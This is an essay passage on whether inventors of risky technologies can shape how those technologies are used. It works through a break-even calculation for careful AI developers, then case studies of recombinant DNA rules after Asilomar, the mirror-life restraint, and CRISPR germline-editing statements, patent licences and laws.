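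Using one source of influence can weaken another. Leicht argues in *Anthropic Against Itself* that Anthropic can no longer be a neutral authority on AI, an advocate of particular policies and a political rebel all at once. Legislators will give evidence of danger less weight if they suspect that a company published it to win a political argument.

Some people who take a middle view also have modest expectations. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that even limited or temporary restraint could do significant good, though it concedes that the costs may sometimes outweigh the benefits. If so, a builder's influence could be worthwhile even if it lasted only a year or two, as long as it came at the right time.

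### A break-even sum

A calculation with illustrative numbers helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a careful company brings dangerous AI forward by 3 months, and each month of lost preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Building then raises the chance by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 points. Suppose the company also has a 10% chance of gaining influence that would lower the chance of catastrophe by 5 points. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points, so building does more harm than good. If the chance of influence is 15%, the expected reduction is 0.75 points and building is worthwhile. The break-even chance is 12%.

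Building is therefore worthwhile if

*chance of influence × value of that influence > months brought forward × added risk per month*.

The break-even chance changes a lot when any of the other three quantities changes:

| Assumption changed | Cost of building (points) | Chance of influence needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 12% |
| AI arrives 1 month sooner, not 3 | 0.2 | 4% |
| AI arrives 12 months sooner, not 3 | 2.4 | 48% |
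| Each lost month adds 0.05 points, not 0.2 | 0.15 | 3% |
| Influence is worth 1 point, not 5 | 0.6 | 60% |

Much of the dispute is about these four quantities. People who think powerful AI is coming anyway believe the number of months is close to zero, and Samin disagrees. Burja and Lerangis give reasons to expect a low chance of influence. Coxon complains that safety work is inadequate to the pressure on it, which mostly concerns how much the influence is worth. Amodei's case for slowing down implies that each month matters a good deal, which also makes any speed-up that Anthropic causes more harmful.

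The quantities also affect each other. A company at the front of the field may have a better chance of influence than one close behind, but it probably also brings AI forward by more. For a single employee, both the expected influence and the speed-up are much smaller. An employee whose work brings AI forward by one day would need only about a 1 in 750 chance of a five-point gain. But very few employees could ever make that much difference.

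The sum leaves out several things that could reverse the answer:

- **What the builders could have done from outside.** Only the extra influence that comes from building should count. If they would have had a 4% chance as academics or campaigners, a 15% chance as builders is an improvement of 11 points. The expected gain is then 0.55 points, and building loses again.
- **Harmful influence.** A company might use its standing to weaken a law, or its safety policy might persuade legislators that they don't need one.
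- **Other builders making the same calculation.** If three companies each speed AI up by 3 months in the hope of winning the same law, they cost 1.8 points between them, but the world gets the law only once.
- **The benefits of AI.** If AI cures diseases, people gain when it arrives sooner.
- **Consent.** Some people think it is wrong to put others' lives at risk without their agreement, even if the expected result is good.

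Nobody can reliably tell a 10% chance of influence from a 15% chance, and the people making the estimate often have a job or a company that depends on the answer. Working through the calculation can still show someone which facts would change their mind about building, though it can't settle whether they should.

### The cruxes

Five questions seem to matter most:

1. **Do early rules last?** Builders may be able to write the first rules for a technology because nobody else understands it yet. If those rules survive when the technology spreads and becomes profitable, a short lead can produce long influence. If they don't, the value of that influence is small.
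2. **Can ownership or design limit use?** A patent holder or a company that controls access can refuse a customer without persuading anyone. This achieves little if the customer can get an equivalent technology elsewhere.
3. **Can a builder refuse a state?** The case for building is much stronger if a company can turn down a government and survive with its restriction intact. If the government can force the company to give way or simply replace it, Burja and Lerangis's thesis applies to owners as well as advisers.
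4. **Do safety-minded people control their own companies?** Founders may lose control to investors, and staff may be unable to stop a release they think is dangerous. Good intentions inside a company affect use only if the people who have them can win an argument that costs it money.
5. **Does their presence slow the rest of the field or speed it up?** A careful company might spread safeguards and help to pass laws, but it might also attract money and talent to the race and teach its rivals how to build better models. Someone who thinks the second effect is larger could answer yes to the other four questions and still be against building.

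## Writing the first rules: biologists and recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, the biologists who invented gene splicing also wrote the first safety rules for it. They suspended some of their experiments while they worked out precautions. A US government agency issued guidelines based on their recommendations within 16 months of their main meeting. Their experience is a good test of whether rules written by inventors last, and whom they bind.

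To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts two pieces of DNA from different sources with an enzyme that leaves short "sticky" ends, lets the ends pair up, and seals the joins with another enzyme. One piece is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium copies separately from its chromosome. The biologist then puts the combined molecule into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene as it multiplies and sometimes makes the gene's product, such as human insulin. Biologists usually used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which worried some of them because other strains of *E. coli* live in people, as Singer (1977) points out in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*.

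### From a postponed experiment to a moratorium

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from the tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. She described the plan at a summer course on animal viruses run by Robert Pollack, who feared that gut bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people and urged Berg to stop. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg saw no real danger at first. But Mertz gave up the project, and Berg suspended the work that winter. The initial warning therefore came from someone who knew the field well but wasn't developing the technique.

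Berg's laboratory lost its lead because of the decision. In 1972 Mertz found a much easier way to join pieces of DNA, but sterilised the resulting molecules instead of putting them into bacteria. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen were working with bacterial plasmids, not tumour viruses, and in 1973 they used the method to copy recombinant DNA in *E. coli*. Later that year they copied frog DNA with John Morrow, another of Berg's students, and Berg found out only afterwards. Cohen and Boyer became the technique's legal inventors. Berg prevented one worrying experiment but hardly slowed the technique, because other people could develop it with less alarming genes.

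Boyer announced the first result at a research conference in June 1973. The scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made their request public in a letter. The Academy formed a committee, which Berg chaired.

In July 1974 the committee called for a moratorium in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that their strains didn't already carry. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The committee admitted that it was acting on potential rather than demonstrated risks. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the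 National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted about seven months.

### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to end the moratorium. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution, ranging from ordinary good practice, such as wearing laboratory coats and not eating at work, to working behind air locks and showering on the way out. The scientists also thought that nobody should yet do certain experiments, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous germs.

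The agreement wasn't unanimous. Cohen and James Watson, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against the organisers' document, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg (Grace, *The Asilomar Conference*, 2015).

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's biomedical research, had meanwhile set up an advisory committee, as Berg's group had requested. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines combined physical containment, which keeps organisms inside the laboratory, with biological containment, which uses organisms that would struggle to survive outside it.

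| Level | What it involved |
|---|---|
| P1 | Standard good practice for handling microbes |
| P2 and P3 | Increasingly strict procedures and equipment, such as safety cabinets and low air pressure to keep microbes from drifting out |
| P4 | An isolated facility built for maximum containment |
| EK1 | An ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, which doesn't usually settle in the human gut |
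| EK2 | Bacteria, plasmids or viruses weakened so that laboratory tests showed the foreign DNA would almost never survive outside |
| EK3 | An EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals and other relevant environments |

The NIH assigned each permitted *E. coli* experiment both a P level and an EK level, so bacteria that escaped through a faulty filter, for example, would probably die. It also prohibited some experiments, such as putting the gene for botulinum toxin into bacteria or deliberately releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA.

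### Why biologists complied

It helped that few people could do this research. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), microbiologist Michael Imperiale says the number was so tiny that they could, in a way, keep things under control. Many of these researchers also relied on NIH grants to keep their laboratories open, and the NIH made following its guidelines a condition of funding.

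Scientists were also afraid of harsher rules. Lawyers at Asilomar warned them that if they didn't take the lead, people who knew less about the research and cared less about letting it continue would. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* suggests that this is typical. It found only six somewhat similar cases and concluded that people are more likely to govern themselves when the risk is salient, the field is small and a government looks ready to act. Support from respected scientists and from gatekeepers such as journals also helps.

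The biologists had most of these advantages, but only their expert standing came from having built the technology. That standing let them draft the recommendations, but enforcing them required a funder willing to withhold money.

### Whom the guidelines did not bind

At first the guidelines applied only to research that the NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded (Johnson 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*). The guidelines still did not bind private companies, although most chose to comply.

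Even scientists who had to follow the rules sometimes failed to when a valuable discovery was close. In early 1977 a researcher working on the rat insulin gene at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. After realising the mistake, the scientists kept working with the resulting bacteria for a time before destroying them.

Boyer's company, Genentech, found a legal way round the guidelines. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so the company arranged for chemists to make an artificial gene, which it used to produce insulin in bacteria in 1978. The guidelines had led Genentech to use a gene without the unknown fragments of animal or virus DNA that worried the NIH.

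Stanford might have used a patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines. It applied for one on Cohen and Boyer's technique in November 1974, during the moratorium. When colleagues complained, Cohen said that Stanford intended to make compliance a condition of companies' licences. This would have restricted how the technique was used even in work the NIH did not fund. However, Yi finds little evidence that anyone effectively regulated the technology's use in the commercial races that followed.

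The organisers of Asilomar deliberately excluded the genetic engineering of humans and military uses, and Baltimore set both aside at the opening session. They had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control research, but decided against it. In 1982 the NIH's committee also declined to prohibit using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, because it thought the Biological Weapons Convention already did so. Governments had negotiated that treaty, which came into force a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The inventors' rules therefore covered laboratory accidents but added nothing to the law on weapons.

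### Rules written by the neighbours

In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory in densely populated Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings. The city council then imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board whose members included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders.

The board reported in January 1977 that scientists should not decide questions of risk and benefit among themselves. It allowed research to go ahead but recommended more safeguards than the NIH required. The council made the NIH guidelines legally binding in the city, banned work that needed P4 containment and created a committee to supervise the universities. Baltimore, who worked at MIT, complained that the city was forbidding experiments that the NIH allowed.

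This law became more important when biotechnology companies arrived, because it applied to them too. Some companies in California chose towns that took less interest in regulation. But Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, found that Biogen preferred Cambridge in 1980, partly to be near Harvard and MIT and partly because the city had already debated recombinant DNA. Nearby towns had not, and might ban the work after a company had spent millions on a building.

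The council had accidentally repealed its rules in 1978, and Biogen worked with the city to write new ones. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a full annual review of its permit. By 2024, 90 communities around Boston had their own regulations. Scheffler estimates that companies soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA, so the local rules covered most of the activity that the NIH guidelines left to voluntary compliance.

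The people of Cambridge hadn't invented recombinant DNA technology, but they influenced how companies used it, and for longer than the strict version of the NIH guidelines lasted. Much of their law's content still came from the biologists who had invented the technology, because the law required researchers to follow the NIH guidelines.

### Congress gives up and the NIH relaxes

Congress considered doing the same for the whole country. Four committees held hearings in 1977, and members' proposals ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping the research until someone had assessed the risks. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor before that Congress ended in 1978. A narrower bill in 1980 would have required people not covered by the guidelines to report their work to the government, but it also failed. Cohen was among the scientists who campaigned against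 legislation.

The NIH soon began to relax its guidelines, as researchers gained experience and the dangers did not appear. American and European scientists coordinated efforts to loosen the requirements, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, and the version issued in December 1978 suggested that people who wanted special precautions should have to justify them. In 1980 the NIH lowered the requirements for some work with *E. coli* K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies. It exempted research with that strain altogether in July 1981.

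That year Baltimore and another scientist proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The NIH's committee, which by then included more people from outside biology, voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions that received NIH money. In July 1996 the NIH proposed abolishing the committee as part of a change in how the agency oversaw gene therapy, and NIH (1997) reports receiving 71 written comments from scientists, companies, patients' groups and others. The committee and the guidelines still existed in 2015, though Grace writes that the guidelines placed few constraints on research by then.

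The scientists at Asilomar had said that precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as people learned more about the risks, so relaxing the rules wasn't necessarily a failure. But the evidence of safety arrived at about the same time as the commercial opportunities, so it is hard to tell how long the rules would have lasted if safety had been expensive.

### Self-restraint or a way to avoid the law

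Admirers and critics of Asilomar often agree that it helped scientists avoid legislation. *Pathogen Security* presents this as an achievement because scientists who acted early escaped restrictive laws, and the NIH could update its guidelines as scientists learned more. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's real legacy is this approach to self-regulation, not any specific rule. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, objects that scientists who regulate themselves narrow the discussion to the risks they know best, which limits the kinds of control society can consider. Scientists who organised a 2015 meeting on gene editing nevertheless modelled it on Asilomar.

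Sheldon Krimsky, a sociologist and historian of the controversy who served on Cambridge's review board, complained that the scientists at Asilomar concentrated on the experiments they wanted to do and neglected commercial uses and misuse. According to Scheffler, the historian Susan Wright argued that Congress's "non-decision" on private research mattered a great deal because it left companies without federal rules.

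The scientists' motives were probably mixed. Berg suspended the tumour-virus work in 1971, before there was any serious prospect of a law, even though this set back his laboratory's research. That is good evidence of sincere concern. The campaign against legislation and the 1981 proposal to make the guidelines voluntary fit the critics' account better.

Cambridge's review board is a rough check on whether the scientists were too lenient with themselves. The board had no grants to protect and spent months on the question, yet it accepted most of the research on terms close to the NIH's. This suggests that the scientists assessed laboratory hazards reasonably. It doesn't resolve Krimsky's complaint about what the scientists left out, because the board also decided that the philosophical questions about genetic engineering were outside its remit.

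Grace concluded that the dangers discussed at Asilomar were close to nonexistent, although experts still disagree about whether the scientists should have known this in 1975. The conference did improve laboratory safety. Researchers were moving into the field without training in how to handle microbes, and the new rules required them to learn. Grace also thinks the conference plausibly averted regulation. MIRI notes in its summary of her report that whether this was good for society depends on whether such research is better left unregulated.

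Since the danger wasn't real, Asilomar is little evidence of whether such rules would work against a serious threat. Grace gives the example of dangerous organisms that escape about once a month, and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the precautions halve the problem, but if a single outbreak would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. One of Asilomar's main precautions was also weaker than scientists believed, because the supposedly disabled *E. coli* turned out to be hardier than expected.

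It is also unclear whether the scientists would have paused for longer if the evidence had been worrying but inconclusive. Many of them wanted to get on with their experiments, and some thought it wrong in principle to constrain science. They showed that inventors can agree to pause for a few months and then to work more safely, but they never had to give up the technology.

### Mirror life

Biologists now face that harder choice. Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves, and life normally uses only one of them. Nobody has yet made a mirror bacterium, which would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise one, so it could cause disease in people, animals and plants.

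Some synthetic biologists had hoped to build mirror bacteria, which could, for example, produce large quantities of mirror-image drugs. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how their enthusiasm faded once they discussed the idea with scientists in other fields. In December 2024 an international group, including some who had been working towards mirror bacteria, warned of the dangers in the journal *Science* and called for the work not to proceed. As in 1971, the people closest to the technology changed their minds after talking to outsiders. This time the technology did not yet exist, so refusing to build it could still prevent its spread.

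The appeal attracted wide support. In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference, and nearly 100 experts signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. Scientists held further meetings in Paris, Manchester and the United States that year. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In February 2026 the World Health Organization explained why mirror life could plausibly cause catastrophic harm, according to ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026).

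These are mostly statements and recommendations, and funders and governments have been slower to turn them into rules. The UK's national research funder added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, was disappointed that there was no immediate moratorium. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

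Scientists still disagree about which mirror-life research to restrict. Mirror-image proteins could make useful medicines because they seem to last longer in the body, and making them doesn't require a living mirror cell. But other biologists are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch, and progress in both fields would make a mirror cell easier to produce. BBC Science Focus reports that the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to create mirror life was growing, and that laboratories had already built some of the basic parts. A ban on only the final step would allow that work to continue, while a ban on earlier steps would be safer but would restrict more research and be harder for researchers to agree on.

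The biologists of 1975 could rely on a small field and a powerful funder. Imperiale finds it hard to imagine a meeting like Asilomar happening again, because the tools for altering genes have become cheap and widespread. The scientists who now refuse to build mirror life are recognized experts, and so far people have listened to them for that reason. They still need funders and governments to impose rules on people who didn't sign their statement.

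## Restricting uses through patents and joint statements: the CRISPR pioneers

In the 1970s the NIH could make biologists follow safety rules by threatening to withhold their grants. CRISPR made it much easier to change genes, and many of its inventors worried most that it would be used to make genetically altered babies. They had no similar enforcer to prevent that use, so they tried to prevent it with joint statements, which relied on their standing as experts. The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts that owns some of the main patents, also wrote restrictions into its licences. By then the technology was cheap and had spread around the world.

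CRISPR comes from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short piece of RNA guides an enzyme, usually Cas9, to a matching stretch of DNA, where the enzyme cuts both strands. When the cell repairs the break, it may disable the gene, or scientists can use the repair to insert a new sequence. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published the method in 2012. If doctors edit a patient's blood cells, the patient's children don't inherit the change. Germline editing alters eggs, sperm or early embryos, so any resulting child could pass the change on to later generations. Scientists can also edit embryos in the laboratory without starting a pregnancy, and many people who oppose edited babies accept that research.

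### Statements from Napa and Washington

Other scientists were applying CRISPR at what Doudna called a "breakneck pace", according to *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology*. In January 2015 she called a small meeting in Napa, California, modelled on Asilomar. Two months later, *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification* (Baltimore, Berg and colleagues, 2015) strongly discouraged attempts at germline editing in patients. Doudna and the Harvard geneticist George Church were among the co-authors.

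That spring a Chinese team led by Huang Junjiu reported the first editing of human embryos, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) describes how the experiment divided scientists. Many in the West condemned it, but a leading Chinese bioethicist defended it as basic research, and George Daley, a Harvard stem cell biologist who had signed the Napa article, thought it gave useful information about how well editing worked.

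In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, China and Britain held a summit in Washington. Doudna helped organise it and Baltimore chaired it, as *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* notes. The organising committee said it would be irresponsible to make edited babies until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. It left regulation to each country but wanted an international forum to develop shared norms. It also recommended revisiting the question regularly, according to the text in *On Human Gene Editing* (Issues in Science and Technology).

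The people who made these statements probably gave up very little. In 1974 Berg's committee asked scientists to postpone experiments that some of them badly wanted to do, but as far as anyone knows, nobody at Napa was planning to make an edited baby. The Napa group also acknowledged that such work was already illegal or tightly regulated in countries with advanced bioscience. A European treaty against it, the Oviedo Convention, had been in force since 1999. The inventors therefore can't take much credit for the existing laws. They may have had more effect on what other scientists considered respectable.

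The agreement soon weakened. In 2017 the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable editing might one day be ethical for serious diseases, under strict conditions. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes heritable editing, argued that this effectively lifted the hold agreed in 2015. Germany's ethics council noticed a similar shift, from forbidding the practice while its risks were unknown to permitting it once they were known. Objections based mainly on safety are likely to weaken as a technology improves.

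### He Jiankui and the people who knew

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from edited embryos. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had altered the CCR5 gene to try to make them resistant to the virus. A court later revealed that there was a third edited baby. He Jiankui describes the children as healthy, but nobody has independently assessed them, according to Zimmer (2026).

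Several American scientists had known something about He Jiankui's project, according to their own accounts and later press reports. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. He objected but remained an adviser until after the news broke. At Stanford, Matthew Porteus had tried to talk He Jiankui out of it, and Stephen Quake had urged him to get ethical approval. Stanford later cleared its researchers of wrongdoing. Michael Deem of Rice University, He Jiankui's former doctoral supervisor, said he had been in China when some participants gave consent, though his lawyers denied that he did research on human subjects.

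He Jiankui had sought out Mello, Porteus and Quake, who were all highly respected experts, but private advice didn't stop him, and none of them raised the alarm publicly. They also had no obvious international body to tell. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended creating a way for people to report such work.

The scientific community punished He Jiankui afterwards. He lost his funding and his laboratory, and could no longer publish his findings in scholarly journals. Doudna doubted that he had expected this, and in Scientific American's *Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Editing Inherited Genes* she called for clear penalties that scientists would know in advance. If she was right, the 2015 statements failed partly because they didn't specify any penalties for scientists who ignored them.

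### The inventors disagree about a moratorium

In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists called for a temporary international moratorium on heritable editing (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing*). Under their plan, countries could still make their own decisions, but only after public discussion within an international framework. The signatories included Charpentier, Berg and Feng Zhang, who had developed CRISPR for use in human cells at the Broad. David Liu, who invented a more precise method called base editing, also signed.

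Doudna, Baltimore, Church and Daley did not join the call for a moratorium, though all four had signed the Napa article. Doudna told reporters that it was "a bit late to be calling for a moratorium" (Reints, 2019) and preferred international requirements with penalties for breaking them. She also worried that a moratorium would drive people into hiding. Church thought that laws in the United States, China and elsewhere were already stricter than the proposed voluntary system. In BioSpace's *Leading Scientists Call for a Moratorium on Specific Types of CRISPR Editing*, Daley asked who would decide when a moratorium should end, and whether calling for one would encourage legislators to ban clinical work altogether.

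Nearly all these scientists agreed that nobody should make edited babies yet, but they disagreed about what to ask for, so governments did not receive a shared demand from the technology's inventors. The heads of the US academies and the Royal Society wrote in support of the moratorium proposal, but the international commission they set up, while concluding in 2020 that heritable editing wasn't yet justified, also described how countries might eventually move towards clinical use. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

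### How a licence can forbid a use

A patent owner can license an invention for some uses and forbid others. A company that goes beyond those limits risks a lawsuit and may lose its licence. Stanford had considered using its gene-splicing patent this way, but the Broad put restrictions in its contracts.

In 2014 the Broad gave Editas Medicine, a company that Zhang had co-founded, an exclusive licence to develop human therapies with CRISPR. Editas agreed not to modify human germ cells or embryos for any purpose, or to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplanting into people. Two years later the agricultural company Monsanto accepted three restrictions, which Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017), in *The rise of the ethical license*, present as a model for other patent owners:

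- **Gene drives.** These spread an altered gene through a wild population and could disrupt ecosystems.
- **Sterile seeds.** Farmers who used them would have to buy new seed every year.
- **Commercial tobacco.** The Broad, as a health research institute, did not want to help increase smoking.

Rozen, the Broad's chief business officer, explained the exceptions in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. For example, companies may edit tobacco plants to manufacture medicines and work on plants that are naturally sterile. Rozen also pointed out that no company had ever sold sterile seeds, although the idea was more than 30 years old.

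These restrictions may not have changed much. Monsanto gave up a seed technology that nobody was selling, and there is no sign that Editas wanted to edit embryos. Better evidence that a licence can limit use would be a case where a company asked for a forbidden use, offered to pay well for it and abandoned the plan when the patent owner refused. The restrictions could still matter later if a forbidden use becomes profitable before the patent expires.

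Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of the first people to propose building CRISPR gene drives, had a more ambitious plan. He wanted to enforce patents against academics who used the drives without disclosing their research plans and the safety and ethical issues. An animal normally passes a particular copy of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive cuts the matching chromosome so that the cell copies the drive onto it, and nearly all the offspring then inherit the altered gene. Releasing a few animals could therefore change a whole species. Esvelt was trying to make scientists work openly, so that others could object before anything left the laboratory.

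The plan requires a patent owner to sue fellow scientists, or convincingly threaten to. Sherkow (2017), in *Patent Protection for CRISPR*, thinks the plan's legal mechanics still have gaps, and notes that universities have rarely sued each other. But Esvelt wanted to restrict academic researchers, whom patent owners usually leave alone.

### Advantages and barriers

Guerrini and colleagues think licences have several advantages over legislation. A patent owner can decide on a restriction alone, so it can act quickly, and an owner that developed the technology may be the first to foresee a troubling use. Courts can enforce licences, unlike most professional guidelines. The owner and the company taking the licence can also fit the terms to the company's business, and the company may respect a restriction more if it helped to negotiate it. The restriction ends when the patent expires, and until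 then legislators have time to work out a longer-term answer.

They also list reasons why owners might not impose restrictions. Companies pay less for a restricted licence, and an institution that needs the money may not want to rule on ethical questions. It would have to take responsibility for difficult judgements about communities it may know little about. Different owners might also choose conflicting terms, and one might sell the right to edit embryos while the others refused.

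Critics doubt that patent owners should make these decisions. *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing* (2021) welcomes restrictions with good aims, but warns that unelected patent owners can just as easily pursue bad ones. Private restrictions might also make governments feel less need to legislate. The article discusses a proposal by the policy scholar Shobita Parthasarathy for governments to control contentious patents, with help from an advisory committee. Government control would be more legitimate but probably slower.

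An earlier case shows how hard it can be to judge a patent owner's motives. The Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation, which owned important patents on human embryonic stem cells, restricted some embryo research in its licences while Congress was threatening to cut federal funding for the field. Some scientists thought the foundation was blocking legitimate research for religious reasons. Sherkow comments that a restriction one scientist considers ethical can seem to another an "unethical impediment to research".

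### Where a licence doesn't reach

Much of the relevant research happens in universities, and the Broad Institute lets academic and nonprofit laboratories use its editing tools for research without a written licence, according to its *Licensing gene editing systems*. A company can even pay for the work if the university plans to publish the results and owns any resulting patents. The Broad says it doesn't license its tools for human germline editing, but it is hard to see how it would enforce this against researchers who have never agreed to any terms. The Broad spread the technology on purpose, because cheap access helps medical research.

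CRISPR patents, like Szilard's on the chain reaction, have no force outside the country or region that granted them. By 2017 Zhang and the Broad had won the first round of their dispute with Doudna and Charpentier in the United States, but patent offices in Europe and China had sided with Doudna and Charpentier. So the Broad's restrictions had less force abroad, where someone else might control the basic method. The American dispute was still going in May 2025, when a US appeals court sent part of it back to the patent office. The original patents will expire in the 2030s, and nobody can use them to restrict anything after that.

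The universities had also handed much of the licensing to companies. The University of California passed its rights to Caribou Biosciences, which Doudna co-founded, and the Broad relied on Editas for human therapies. Sherkow points out that such companies answer to shareholders, although founders who are also inventors may still have some influence.

People can also edit genes with two older tools, zinc finger nucleases and TALENs, though CRISPR is cheaper and easier. The Broad's licensing terms also cover some newer methods, base editing and prime editing. But each new method could have a different owner with different views.

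A licence probably wouldn't have stopped He Jiankui. He worked in China, where the Broad had the weaker patent claim. He also kept his experiment secret, so a patent owner wouldn't have known to sue until the twins were born, when it was too late for damages to prevent the experiment.

### What governments could do instead

Since December 2015, Congress has included a provision in the annual budget that prevents the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from reviewing any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Nobody can lawfully run such a trial without the agency's permission, so the provision works as a ban. Doudna had testified to a House committee about germline editing earlier in 2015. Her testimony may have contributed to the ban, but many members of Congress had other reasons to oppose experiments on embryos, and Congress had restricted federal funding for embryo research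 since the 1990s.

China's 2003 guidelines on stem cell research prohibited heritable editing but set no specific criminal penalty. Prosecutors charged He Jiankui with practising medicine illegally, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. A year later China made it a crime to implant edited embryos in people. Its 2024 ethical guidelines also forbid clinical research on heritable editing, although Zou and colleagues think they are more supportive of scientific innovation than earlier policies.

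| Restriction | Whom it binds | If someone ignores it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' statements | Nobody formally | Colleagues may shun them | Scientists change their minds |
| Broad licences | Companies that need the patents | The Broad can sue or end the licence | The patents expire or the Broad changes its terms |
| US budget provision | Anyone planning a US trial | The trial is unlawful | Congress doesn't renew it |
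| Chinese criminal law | Anyone in China | Prison or a fine | The government changes the law |

A 2020 survey of 96 countries found that 70 had policies against heritable editing and none allowed it, but governments can change their policies. In 2024 South Africa issued research guidelines with a section on heritable editing that Zou and colleagues found more encouraging than other countries' policies. The country's health research ethics council withdrew that section in 2025 after scientists, lawyers, ethicists and patient advocates objected, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). A public consultation began in Pretoria in October 2026. Most of the objectors presumably had no part in inventing CRISPR, but they changed an official policy faster than most of the inventors' statements had.

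### Embryo editing in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, and another scandal could damage public trust in that work. But the next month Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) reported that a Californian company, Bootstrap Bio, was raising money to edit embryos to remove inherited diseases and enhance desirable traits.

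In June 2026 Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University reported a technical advance that could help such companies. The team used base editing, which nicks one strand of DNA and swaps a single genetic letter, to change genes in newly fertilised eggs. Egli had shown in 2020 that ordinary CRISPR could destroy whole chromosomes in embryos, and many scientists took this as further evidence that editing embryos was too dangerous. The new method caused no such large-scale damage. But embryos survived only when the team delivered the editor as a protein, and most ended up as mosaics, with different genes in different cells. *Nature* published the study in September.

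Egli's team did not intend to start any pregnancies, and its members said that clinical use would be premature. Egli said in AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026) that the study should discourage misuse because it demonstrated the risks. The geneticist Fyodor Urnov thought it would encourage misuse by giving "baby improvers" a how-to manual. Both effects are plausible, because a responsible doctor can read a careful study and decide to wait, while a less responsible one can learn from it which problems to solve next.

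The biochemist Alexis Komor says in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses* that American academics had mostly avoided editing embryos because of a "gentleman's agreement". She thinks the Columbia team may have broken it. If so, the agreement lasted about a decade in the United States, even though it carried no penalties. Researchers in China had been using base editing on embryos since 2017.

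Nucleus Genomics, a company that screens embryos and predicts traits such as height and intelligence, will pay for the next stage of Egli's research. Federal money isn't available for this work, so the government can't withhold a grant from it, as the NIH could in the 1970s. Egli wants a public debate but thinks a scientist should provide the data and then "let others take over".

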